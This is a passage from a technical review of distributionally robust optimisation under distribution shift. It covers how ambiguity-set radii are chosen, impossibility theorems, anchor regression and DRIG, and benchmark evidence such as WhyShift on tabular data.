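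If the radius is below 1, this falls as $x$ rises, so the robust decision is $x = 1$, the same as without robustness. If the radius is above 1, it rises with $x$, so the robust decision is $x = 0$, which has a loss of 1 whatever $z$ is. At a radius of exactly 1, all decisions tie. Raising the radius from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore changes the decision from the one chosen without robustness to one that ignores the data.

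If $z$ becomes 2 in use, the best decision is $x = 1/2$, with a loss of zero, while $x = 1$ and $x = 0$ both have a loss of 1. Apart from the tie, no radius leads to $x = 1/2$, though robust satisficing can select values between 0 and 1. The bound doesn't improve either, because $x = 1$ already has the steepest possible slope. The first two terms therefore sum to the larger of $W$ and $\delta$, which is never less than the value for ordinary training. Li and colleagues use the example to illustrate the two sides of the trade, which it does, but in this case the trade never gives a net benefit.

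To compare methods, they assume that the designer has partial information about the shift. If its size is known but its direction is not, they set the radius equal to the size, and their theory then favours distributionally robust training over robust satisficing. They concede that the designer may lack this information, and that training data alone offer no principled way to choose the radius.

### One training set, two futures

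Better formulas would not be enough to determine the radius from training data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the labels switch after training, so that all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats", while the pictures stay the same. The training data, and even a large collection of new unlabeled pictures, would look the same as if nothing had changed.

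A classifier that errs on 5% of the pictures in the unchanged future errs on 95% in the other one. The two error rates sum to 100% for any classifier, so none can guarantee an error below 50% in both futures, and a coin toss achieves 50%. If the ambiguity set contains both futures, the trained model therefore can't have a better guarantee than a coin toss. To be useful, the set has to exclude one of them, but the training data fit both equally well and so give no basis for choosing which.

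Nobody expects cats to become dogs, but the same ambiguity arises in ordinary cases. Suppose a clinic predicts influenza for every patient with a cough. In its training data, half of the patients have influenza. Of those, 90% cough, and so do 30% of the others. The rule errs on 20% of patients. The next winter, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 78%. There are at least two explanations:

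- Coughing has become more common, but a patient with a cough is as likely to have influenza as before. This is covariate shift, and the rule's error rises to about 22%.
- Influenza has spread to 80% of patients, and each illness causes a cough as often as before. Statisticians call this label shift, and the rule's error falls to 14%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that knowing the full training distribution and how often each input occurs in deployment is not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy in deployment. One must also assume something about the kind of shift. Every method of estimating that accuracy depends on such an assumption and may fail if the assumption is wrong.

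*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a standard assumption, such as covariate shift, does not settle the matter. In its example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The training data occupy every second point and all have the label 0, while the deployment data occupy the points in between and all have the label 1.

With six points of each kind, every deployment point lies one small step from a training point. The transport distance between the two sets of inputs equals that step, and packing more points into the line makes it arbitrarily small. The covariate shift assumption holds, because no point has two different labels. A rule that assigns 1 to everything left of a threshold and 0 to the rest can fit either dataset perfectly. But a threshold that is right on all six training points is wrong on at least five of the six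 deployment points. A Wasserstein ball in which the opponent may move inputs but not change labels doesn't contain the deployment data at any radius, because every example in such a ball has the label 0.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the problem without labelled examples from deployment. Under covariate shift, any such algorithm can fail even if the inputs are similar, or if one rule works well on both distributions. They also construct pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the training examples to match the new inputs greatly improves the result in one task and ruins it in the other.

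Sutter and colleagues call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "in general" hopeless, and *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the same word for cases where the two distributions are unrelated. The 2023 paper lets a learner decline to predict if it detects a shift. That helps when the inputs look different, but the learner would not detect a swap of the cat and dog labels, so the paper assumes that some classifier does well on both distributions.

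Any rule that computes the radius from the training data therefore gives the same value in every future that could follow from those data, whether the shift is tiny or enormous. Even knowing the size of the shift would not be enough for a good decision. In the example with loss $|1 - xz|$, suppose the designer knows that $z$ will move by exactly 2. If it moves to 3, the best decision is $x = 1/3$, with a loss of zero. If it moves to −1, that decision has a loss of 4/3, and the best one is $x = 0$.

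These theorems concern the worst case, and models often do work on data somewhat unlike their training data. Ben-David and colleagues accept this, and conclude that the task is to find assumptions that an expert in the field can judge, that have an exact mathematical form, and that are strong enough to yield a guarantee. A radius does well on the last two requirements, but experts have trouble judging whether it holds. A doctor may know whether the patients at a new hospital are older, but has no way to judge whether their distribution is within 0.5 nats of the old one. Sutter and colleagues' condition on the average age is much easier to check, though it describes only one aspect of the shift.

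### The radius as a price

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, give up the idea that the radius should match a real shift. In their account, robust training trades average cost against sensitivity, and the radius sets the rate of exchange. They define the worst-case sensitivity of a decision as the rate at which its expected cost rises when the opponent gets a very small ball:

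$$S = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\max_{Q \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}{g(\varepsilon)}$$

$P$ is the distribution at the centre of the ball, and $g$ is a scale that suits the chosen distance. For smooth divergences, including KL and chi-squared, $S$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. For total variation, which limits how much probability the opponent may reassign, $S$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost.

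The two classifiers from the start are an example of this trade. If only the mix of groups can change, switching from the first to the second raises average error by 0.9 points and cuts the sensitivity to a quarter of what it was. An engineer can consider whether that is worthwhile without claiming to know how far the mix will shift.

With more than two options, Gotoh and colleagues solve the robust problem for a range of radii, plot average performance against sensitivity, and pick a point on the curve. Their earlier work suggests that a little robustness barely lowers average performance. In the portfolio test where resampling chose no robustness, a moderate amount cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its expected value by 0.07%. In the cancer test, doubling the amount that resampling had chosen gave about the same average performance as ordinary training, with almost 40%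 less variance. Ordinary training finds the solution with the best average performance, and a small step away from that peak barely lowers the average. The variance has no peak or trough there, so it can start falling immediately.

They use the same portfolio to criticise radii based on confidence levels. The usual levels of 90%, 95% and 99% all produced very conservative portfolios, and Gotoh and colleagues see no reason why such levels should be related to good performance. The shape of the ball also matters. Protecting against errors in one tail of the cost distribution can make a decision more fragile to errors in the other. For an inventory, one ambiguity set may lead to larger orders and another to smaller ones.

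This is the most transparent use of a radius when nobody knows what shift to expect, because the designer sees how much performance is given up for protection. But the sensitivity describes only very small shifts, and the 2017 theory explicitly excludes large amounts of robustness. The curve also depends on the training data and the distance the designer selected. It can show that protection requires little loss of performance, but it can't answer a regulator who asks whether the system will withstand next year's conditions.

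### Learning the radius

Several papers from 2026 try to replace the fixed radius with one that a model predicts or adjusts. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) corrects the whole ball using data that the forecasting model has not seen. For example, if 20% of actual power outages exceed the level that the model expected only 10% to exceed, the method stretches the upper part of every distribution in the ball to match. This removes systematic errors that would otherwise require a large radius, and it led to better decisions in the paper's tests, including one on outages. The method's guarantee assumes that the calibration examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases. The radius it requires falls to zero as the estimation error falls, so it covers estimation error, which is the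 first of the radius's two jobs.

Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the range of outcomes into regions and give the opponent a separate transport budget in each, so it cannot use the whole budget in the region where it does the most harm. A designer who knows that most of the change will occur in one region can give that region a larger budget. Papagoudis and Boskos set the budgets so that the ball contains a chosen share of the distributions in a class that the user must supply.

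A radius can also vary with circumstances. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a network to forecast the returns of 20 US stocks and to set a radius for each day, larger in turbulent markets. The radius was meant to cover the forecast error on 90% of days but covered it on 75.5%. Guo attributes the shortfall to the training objective, which also rewarded small radii and good returns. The average radius was almost a third smaller than in the same system with a fixed radius, but the portfolio earned slightly less, 26.3% a year compared with 27.5%.

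The paper on learned centres and radii tests the idea more thoroughly. One model predicts the distribution at the centre of the ball, and another predicts how far that centre will be from the true distribution. Split conformal calibration then corrects the predicted distance. For each past task, it calculates how much the true distance exceeded the predicted one. With 99 tasks and a target of 95%, it sorts these errors and adds the 95th smallest to every new prediction. The resulting ball contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 95% if the new task is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the tasks is equally likely. The procedure also needs the true distances for the past tasks, which are rarely available with real data.

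In simulated newsvendor problems, where old and new tasks were alike, the calibrated ball contained the true distribution in 95.5% of 25,000 tasks. But the radius did not affect the orders, because in this version of the problem the cost function has the same maximum slope for every order quantity. A larger radius therefore adds the same amount to the worst-case cost of each quantity and leaves their ranking unchanged.

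Guo then changed the conditions. A method that adapted its forecast to the circumstances of each task contained the true distribution in only 70.3% of 4,000 tasks, against the target of 95%. (The figures rest on a numerical approximation of the distance.) The average hides large differences:

| Condition | True distribution inside the ball |
|---|---|
| Circumstances within the range of the training tasks | 94.7% |
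| Circumstances below that range | 91.0% |
| Circumstances above that range | 76.2% |
| Forecasting model of the wrong form | 19.4% |

A simpler method that ignored the circumstances and centred the ball on the raw data reached 88.8% overall. Adding an extra safety margin raised the adaptive method to 81.4%. The radius was therefore about right where the new tasks resembled the old ones, but far too small where protection mattered most.

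Guo had more success with a controller that enlarged the radius after each miss. In a sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt change, a fixed calibration rule covered 59.3% of the observations and never recovered, while the controller covered 94.9%. The controller's coverage took 123 observations after the change to return to normal, and until then the system was using a radius suited to the old conditions.

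## Estimating plausible shifts from past ones

Engineers cannot tell from one training set how large the next shift will be, but they can measure past shifts by comparing datasets from different hospitals, years or laboratories. They can then build the ambiguity set from how far apart these datasets are and in what ways they differ. The resulting protection is reliable only if future shifts resemble past ones.

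### What the replication projects found

Some of the best data on past shifts come from psychology, where many laboratories have repeated the same experiments with different participants. An early analysis, *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler, 2023), compared original experiments with their replications. It reweighted the participants in each replication to match the original ones on recorded characteristics such as age. If differences in these characteristics explained why the results disagreed, reweighting should have closed the gap, but it rarely closed much of it. Some comparisons were too noisy to be conclusive, while others gave strong evidence that unrecorded factors contributed to the disagreement.

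Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, looked for a weaker relation in a larger dataset. The size of the shift in recorded characteristics might predict the size of the remaining shift, even if the first does not explain the second. Their data came from Pipeline and Many Labs 1, two projects that each ran the same experiments at many sites and together supplied 680 studies from 65 sites on 25 hypotheses. In Pipeline, 25 laboratories with 29 groups of participants independently tested ten hypotheses (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026, *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*). Because the sites recorded both characteristics and responses, the researchers could measure covariate shift and conditional shift instead of assuming that one of them was absent.

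Years of age and points on a questionnaire have no common unit, so the study measures both kinds of shift relative to the spread among participants. If the average age at two sites differs by 2 years, and age has a standard deviation of 10 years, the covariate shift is 0.2. If participants with the same characteristics respond 3 points higher at one site, and such responses have a standard deviation of 20 points, the conditional shift is 0.15. On this scale, the conditional shift in the two projects was too large to ignore but usually no larger than the covariate shift, a pattern that appeared only after standardisation.

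A researcher who knows only the characteristics of people at a new site can therefore bound the shift in their responses. Confidence intervals based on this bound were more reliable than intervals that assume no conditional shift, and narrower than those from a worst-case bound. This is consistent with the theorems on what unlabelled data can reveal, which require an assumption about the unseen part of the shift. *Beyond Reweighting* offers an assumption that people can check against past data.

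### Random and adversarial shifts

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler explain the pattern by supposing that natural shifts are largely random. Many small, unrelated causes, such as local referral habits or the way a laboratory recruits, make some kinds of people slightly more common and others slightly less, with no preferred direction. In the model, the population consists of $J$ equally common types, where a type is a combination of characteristics and outcome. A new site multiplies the share of each type by an independent random weight $W$ with mean 1 and finite variance, and then rescales the shares to sum to one. For any quantity $f$, the average at the new site differs from the old one by about

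$$\tau \cdot \mathrm{sd}(f) \cdot Z, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{J}$$

where $\mathrm{sd}(f)$ is the standard deviation of $f$ and $Z$ is a standard normal random number. The same $\tau$ applies to age, to responses and to a model's loss, which is why a shift in one says something about the likely size of a shift in the others.

An opponent can raise a model's average loss much more than a random shift of the same size typically would. With 400 types whose weights are 0.5 or 1.5 at random, the variance of the weights is 0.25 and $\tau$ is 0.025, so a typical shift moves the average loss by 0.025 standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence of such a shift is about 0.25. In a ball of that radius, an opponent can raise the average loss by $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ standard deviations, 20 times as much. The ratio is $\sqrt{J}$ in general, because independent changes mostly cancel out,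 while the opponent chooses changes that all raise the loss.

If shifts are random, a far smaller radius is enough for a model chosen in advance. Its loss rises by more than $2\tau$, or 0.05 standard deviations, at only about one new site in forty, and a ball of radius $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ already allows for a rise of that size. This radius is a hundredth of the one needed to contain the deployment distribution. It is enough because the deployment distribution, though well outside the ball, almost never lies in the direction that harms the model most.

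This reading also weakens the case for robust training. The weights average 1, so any model's expected loss, averaged over possible new sites, equals its expected loss on the training distribution. Ordinary training therefore gives the best average result, and robust training can only make the loss vary less from site to site.

Jin and Rothenhäusler estimate $\tau$ from recorded characteristics alone. Suppose two sites have 400 people each, and the squared differences between their standardised characteristics average 0.01. Sampling noise accounts for $1/400 + 1/400 = 0.005$, which leaves $\tau^2 = 0.005$. The average outcome at the first site then predicts the average at the second to within 0.17 standard deviations with 95% confidence, compared with 0.10 if the shift is ignored. Their full model also includes systematic shifts, such as when a hospital specialises in older patients. They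 correct the systematic shift by reweighting and treat the random shift as extra variance.

### Sets stretched along past directions

Systematic differences have a direction as well as a size, but a ball around the training distribution limits only their size. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, 2026) point out that a ball large enough to cover the relevant shifts may also include shifts that could never occur, while a smaller ball may miss some of the relevant ones.

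Hospitals might differ widely in how much of a drug they prescribe but hardly at all in their patients' body temperature. In past data, say, the average dose shifted by up to 3 units and the average temperature by up to 0.3. Two models, A and B, both have a mean squared error of 1 on the training data. A shift of $s$ units in dose adds $(0.5s)^2$ to A's error, and a shift of $s$ units in temperature adds $(0.6s)^2$ to B's. An ellipse with semi-axes of 3 units in dose and 0.3 in temperature fits the past shifts, while a ball needs a radius of 3 to cover them.

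| | No shift | Worst case in the ball | Worst case in the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 4.24 | 1.03 |

Training against the ball selects model A, which does worse than model B under every large shift that has occurred. A ball of radius 0.3 also selects model A, because it allows equally small shifts in dose and temperature. Training against the ellipse selects model B. But if temperature ever shifted by 3 units, model B's error would rise to 4.24, and the past data would not have shown that such a shift was possible.

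Anchor regression learns such a stretched set from data. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from an "anchor", an outside variable that makes parts of the data differ, such as the hospital or the year. With hospitals as the anchor, the method chooses the coefficients $\beta$ of a linear model that minimise

$$\sum_{e} \left[ \sum_{i \in e} (y_i - x_i^\top \beta)^2 + (\gamma - 1)\, n_e\, \bar{r}_e^{\,2} \right]$$

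where $n_e$ is the number of patients in hospital $e$ and $\bar{r}_e$ is the model's average error there. At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises a model that predicts too high in one hospital and too low in another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, the method minimises the worst expected squared error over shifts in the directions in which the hospitals differed, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as the differences in the data.

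One of their examples fits the drug case. Half of the hospitals prescribe one unit more than average and half one unit less. Doctors also prescribe more to severely ill patients, but nobody recorded severity. Each unit of the drug raises the outcome by 1, and each unit of severity raises it by 2. A model predicts the outcome as $b$ times the dose. If prescribing shifts by $t$ units from the average, its mean squared error is

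$$(1-b)^2 (t^2 + 1) + (3-b)^2 + 1$$

Ordinary regression gives $b = 5/3$, because a high dose is also a sign of severe illness. The causal effect is $b = 1$. Minimising the error at $t^2 = \gamma$ gives $b = (\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$, or about 1.29 when $\gamma = 5$.

| Shift in prescribing | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
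| 1 (as in the training data) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The causal model is unaffected by any change in prescribing, but it performs worse than the others when the change is small. Anchor regression has the lowest possible worst-case error for shifts of up to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ units. The causal model also has no general protection against other kinds of shift. In a second example, where the hidden variable shifts instead of $X$, it does worse than ordinary and anchor regression at every size of shift.

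Anchor regression uses only differences in averages. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend it to differences in spread with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It starts from a reference environment, the one with the least disturbance, and minimises

$$L_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \left( L_e(b) - L_0(b) \right)$$

where $L_0$ is the expected loss in the reference environment, $L_e$ the expected loss in environment $e$, and the weights $\omega_e$ sum to one. In one of their examples, the second of two environments disturbs the input by a random amount with mean 0.5 and variance 1, which is a mean square of 1.25. With $\gamma = 5$ and equal weights, DRIG protects against disturbances with a mean square of up to 3.125. Their formula for anchor regression gives only 1.125, because anchor regression magnifies the mean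 and leaves the variance as it was. Group DRO has no setting like $\gamma$, so it cannot prepare for disturbances larger than those in the data.

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on human cells in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. They trained it on 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten sets of cells, each with a disturbance to one of ten measured genes. They then tested it on the 50 disturbances to other genes where regression fitted to undisturbed cells had done worst. DRIG's largest error fell as $\gamma$ rose to about 5, then levelled off. The choice of test cases favours any alternative to that regression, but DRIG also had a lower worst-case error than anchor regression and group DRO. In a second test, the methods used data from intensive-care patients in four US regions to predict heart rates in a Boston hospital. DRIG did best again, while anchor regression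 was no better than ordinary regression on the pooled data. With only one test hospital and 67 patients, this is weak evidence about which method to prefer.

A far larger study, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025), supports the general approach. It applied anchor regression and a version built from decision trees to data on 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. The hospitals differed in equipment, prescribing habits and admission rules. The anchor methods improved predictions for hospitals outside the training data, and the gains were largest for the hospitals least like those in the training data.

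The designer still has to choose $\gamma$. Shen and colleagues concede that this takes expert judgement when there are no data from the deployment site, as does choosing a radius in most robust methods. But $\gamma$ is easier to judge than a radius in nats. A value of 4 prepares the model for shifts twice as large as the differences among the hospitals in the data, and a doctor who knows those hospitals can say whether that seems enough. When unlabelled data from the new site are available, a variant of DRIG uses them to choose $\gamma$ and the weights so that the robustness set fits the new inputs.

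### Directions from experts or from a single dataset

Many developers have only one dataset. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, let them describe the likely shift one feature at a time, from historical records or expert estimates. Their motivating case is a survey used to predict homelessness, in which a reworded question can change some answers and leave others alone. For each numerical feature, the developer states a range $u$ and the probability $\rho$ that the shift stays within it. The method turns these into the cost of moving the feature by one unit in a Wasserstein distance:

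$$\text{cost} = \frac{-\log(1-\rho)}{u}$$

In the example with two features, an expert might be 90% sure that the dose will shift by at most 3 units and the temperature by at most 0.3. The costs are then 0.77 and 7.7 per unit. For a question with four possible answers, a 95% chance that an answer stays the same gives a cost of 4.0 for changing it, while a 70% chance gives 1.9.

The radius is $-\log\theta$, where the developer picks $\theta$ between 0 and 1. With $\theta = 0.1$ it is 2.3, which is just enough to move every patient's dose by 3 units or every temperature by 0.3. In tests on public datasets, the largest gains over the best earlier robust method were a 36% cut in average calibration error and a 48% increase in the worst-case area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases. Typical gains were smaller. Sun and colleagues also report good results when the expert's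 estimates were imprecise. The method assumes that the proportions of the two outcomes stay the same and that shifts are as likely to go up as down, so a steady trend would need a different formula.

Yang and colleagues create artificial environments from one dataset by reweighting patients according to the model's own predictions. Suppose a model has a squared error of 1 on patients with low predictions and 3 on patients with high ones. Its average error is 2 at a hospital where the two groups are equally large and 2.6 at one where 80% of patients have high predictions. A model with an error of 2.1 in both groups would have that same error at both hospitals. The method adds a penalty for differences in error between environments to the ordinary loss, which favours the second model.

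The artificial environments change only how often each kind of input occurs, so they do not protect against conditional shift. Under further assumptions the method also recovers the causal model, but Yang and colleagues note that one of these, about how the outcome arises, cannot be tested with data from a single distribution. On the gene data, combining their penalty with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings, so real environments remained useful where they existed.

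### Whether the next shift will resemble past ones

The replication evidence depends on which sites researchers chose. The leader of the Pipeline project invited laboratories where theory predicted that the original finding would replicate, which probably kept the shifts small and unsystematic. Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore tested their methods on three collections. In Pipeline, their 95% intervals were reliable, and for one hypothesis their error was up to 40% lower than that of a standard correction for covariate shift. In the second collection, researchers had deliberately picked 13 groups of participants to differ, and the intervals still covered the true value at least as often as intended. In the third, census data from one US state were used to predict the share of people in another who earn over $50,000. The intervals improved on the standard ones but still missed the true value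 too often for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that outcomes may have shifted more than the recorded characteristics did, which the bound from the replication projects would miss. They propose testing how conclusions change when $\tau$ is larger for outcomes.

Another remedy is to choose sites deliberately. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) uses the random-shift model to rank data sources before anyone pays for them. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) chooses a fixed number of sites to minimise the worst error over all deployment populations within a given radius of the candidate sites. Because this procedure takes the radius as an input, it cannot be used to estimate the radius.

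The number of sites matters as much as which sites are chosen. If shifts follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five sites, and from 0.8 to 1.3 times with 30. A designer with data from five hospitals could therefore be preparing for shifts a third of the true size.

Rare, large events are harder to allow for. If a pandemic occurs on average once in 50 years, a ten-year record has about an 82% chance of containing none. The random-shift model also excludes such events, because it assumes every shift is made up of many small, independent changes, whereas a pandemic changes many things at once for the same reason. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025), which extends the model to changes over time, calls this assumption strong. Jin and Rothenhäusler's diagnostic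 can flag a characteristic that has moved further than random shifts would explain, but only once data from the new conditions have arrived. A larger $\gamma$ helps if the event resembles past shifts on a bigger scale, but it doesn't protect against shifts in a direction in which the past data never varied.

Using a system can also cause a shift. In the setting Hashimoto and colleagues studied, users whom the system served poorly stopped using it, so they were missing from the next training set. In a hospital, a model that predicts circulatory failure leads doctors to treat patients earlier, so fewer of the patients it rates as high-risk go on to develop it. This changes the relation between inputs and outcomes, and records from before the system was introduced contain no example of that change, however many hospitals they cover. A hospital could obtain examples by switching the system on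 in randomly chosen wards and using the switch as an anchor. The trial would capture the doctors' first reactions, but not the habits they form after years of relying on the system.

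## Whether robust training helps on real shifts

Theory gives guarantees for a robust model inside its ambiguity set, but only tests on real data can show whether it does better than an ordinary model in another state, year or hospital. The results vary with the kind of shift, the data used for tuning and the ordinary model chosen for comparison.

### A testbed of natural shifts

The broadest evidence comes from tabular data, where each row is a person or an event and each column is a recorded feature. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a testbed built from US census records and data on taxi rides and road accidents. In one task, a model trained on Californians must predict which Puerto Ricans earn at least $50,000 a year. In other tasks, the data shifts from Nebraska to Louisiana, from New York City to Bogotá,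 or from 2010 to 2017.

The first version compared 22 methods, including CVaR and chi-squared training, variants of both that resist outliers, and group DRO. For each task, the team tried 200 configurations of each method and picked the one that did best on held-out data from the source, since an engineer usually has no data from the target.

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues published an expanded version, with Wang as first author, that covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. The robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones, and their performance varied greatly with the type of shift. The model class and how it was tuned mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

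In the first version, the DRO methods for reweighting examples used neural networks, while the best ordinary methods were tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The robust methods were competitive on three of the seven selected tasks, and tree ensembles on six. Tree ensembles lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods, so their lead on the target may come from a better fit to the source. A team with an ordinary neural network may therefore gain more by switching to XGBoost than to a robust neural network.

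Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* analysed 10,000 robust models that differed in model class, tuning rule, and the distance and radius that define the ambiguity set. Model class had the largest effect on accuracy in a new state. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent between predicting income and predicting public health insurance. Robust training was unreliable even when models were scored on accuracy in the worst state, which is close to what the training is meant to improve.

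Namkoong's explanation is that the distributions the opponent chooses do not resemble real states. For example, when he trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from KL training on the insurance task, their accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but their overall accuracy dropped a lot. Restricting the opponent to a few variables might be more realistic, but performance then varied widely with the choice of variables. The largest change between Nebraska and Louisiana was in how insurance coverage depends on income, and an engineer with data only from Nebraska could not have measured that change.

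### Separating the two kinds of shift

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to conditional shift. Their evidence comes from a method that splits a loss of performance into parts, which *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced. Let $P$ be the source and $Q$ the target, and let $L_P(x)$ and $L_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ in each. The two can be compared only on inputs that occur in both places, so the method defines a shared distribution $S$ with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. The increase in loss is then

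$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[L_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q - L_P]}_{\text{conditional shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]}_{\text{covariate shift}}$$

Suppose 80% of workers in the source have office jobs and 20% have manual jobs, while the target has the reverse mix. The shared distribution has equal numbers of each. The model is wrong about 10% of office workers and 20% of manual workers in the source, compared with 22% and 27% in the target.

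| Mix of workers | Error rates | Total error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 12.0% | – |
| Shared | Source | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| Shared | Target | 24.5% | 9.5 |
| Target | Target | 26.0% | 1.5 |

Conditional shift accounts for 9.5 of the 14 points. With real data, the shared distribution comes from a classifier that estimates the probability that each input came from the target. Inputs it cannot confidently assign to either place get the most weight.

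In the 2023 testbed, accuracy fell by more than 8 points on 169 pairs, and in 87% of these, conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop. Zeng, Liu and colleagues examined 7,650 pairs from three census datasets in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* and also found conditional shift to be more common in tables, in contrast to images. A photograph usually contains most of what someone needs to label it, but a row in a table leaves out much of what determines a person's income.

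Conditional shift also makes it harder to choose a model. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a strong linear relation between accuracy before and after a shift, so the model that is most accurate before a shift is usually the most accurate after it. In the WhyShift data, when Liu and colleagues created a pure covariate shift by changing the mix of ages, a linear fit explained 84% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, where conditional shift caused 89% of the drop in accuracy, a linear fit explained only 19%.

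The two benchmarks differ partly by design. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* that TableShift and DomainBed, an image benchmark, contain features whose relation to the answer stays stable, so they mainly test covariate shift. Liu and colleagues raise a similar problem with older tests that train on the largest demographic group and test on the smallest. A model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group, so these tests involved little conditional shift.

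### From California to Puerto Rico

An XGBoost model trained on 20,000 Californians predicted income correctly for 81.7% of Californians but only 71.4% of Puerto Ricans. To find the cause, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each place and used a small decision tree to describe the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Such jobs require communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the team suspected that proficiency in English was the missing factor.

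The dataset had no column for English, but the census survey behind it did. With this column added, the model scored 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, which cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1.

An invented example shows why adding one column can help so much. Suppose that in both California and Puerto Rico, 70% of managers who speak English well have a high income, compared with 30% of those who do not. If 95% of managers in California and 25% in Puerto Rico speak English well, then 68% of managers in California and 40% in Puerto Rico have a high income. Without the column, the best prediction for a manager is "high" in California and "low" in Puerto Rico. But the model receives the same input in both places and must give the same prediction, so no ambiguity set can make it right in both. The extra column turns the conditional shift into a covariate shift, which a model can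 learn to handle if the training data include enough managers who do not speak English well.

Adding the English column helped when the model moved from California to Puerto Rico, but it brought no significant improvement from California to South Dakota. The team also found this remedy only after seeing Puerto Rican data, and they describe the case study as a heuristic illustration. Adding 250 Puerto Ricans from the groups where the relation had changed to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

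Duan and colleagues describe a similar reversal at a US online retailer. The retailer trained models to predict which customers would stop buying, using customers who had joined between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it launched its first "buy one, get two free" offer, after years of discounts of at most 20%. For customers who joined about a year later, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for XGBoost. Large discounts by email were associated with a higher risk of leaving before the offer and a lower risk after it.

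One proposal uses an ambiguity set with a separate limit for each kind of shift. For conditional shift, the engineer trains a second model on data from another region or period. The opponent then searches for examples that the first model gets wrong and the second gets right, because the relation between inputs and outcomes probably differs there. To set both limits, the engineer leaves out one region or period at a time and picks the values that work best on the part left out. This is a sensible use of past variation, but every earlier period at this retailer had only small discounts, so comparing those periods would not have shown how customers respond to a much larger offer.

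### Favourable results from 2025 and 2026

Better algorithms can produce gains that older robust methods did not. In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) note that most DRO algorithms use plain gradient steps, while most successful training of neural networks uses adaptive steps, which are scaled for each parameter. Their method, ALSO, combines adaptive steps with weights on the examples or groups. It replaces the radius with a penalty on the weights' KL divergence from chosen starting weights, and the penalty's strength is tunable.

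ALSO beat ordinary training with AdamW, a standard adaptive optimiser, on all 14 tabular datasets tested, which had shifts, unequal classes or heavy-tailed outcomes. Most gains were small. On eight regression tasks, the typical error fell by 1.8% and 2.3% on two datasets and by less than 0.5% on the other six. FastDRO, the method of Levy and colleagues, beat AdamW on seven of the 14 datasets, tied on one and lost on six. DRAGO, a recent method with fast convergence in theory, beat AdamW on one. These figures are consistent with the WhyShift results on older methods and suggest that part of the problem was the optimiser.

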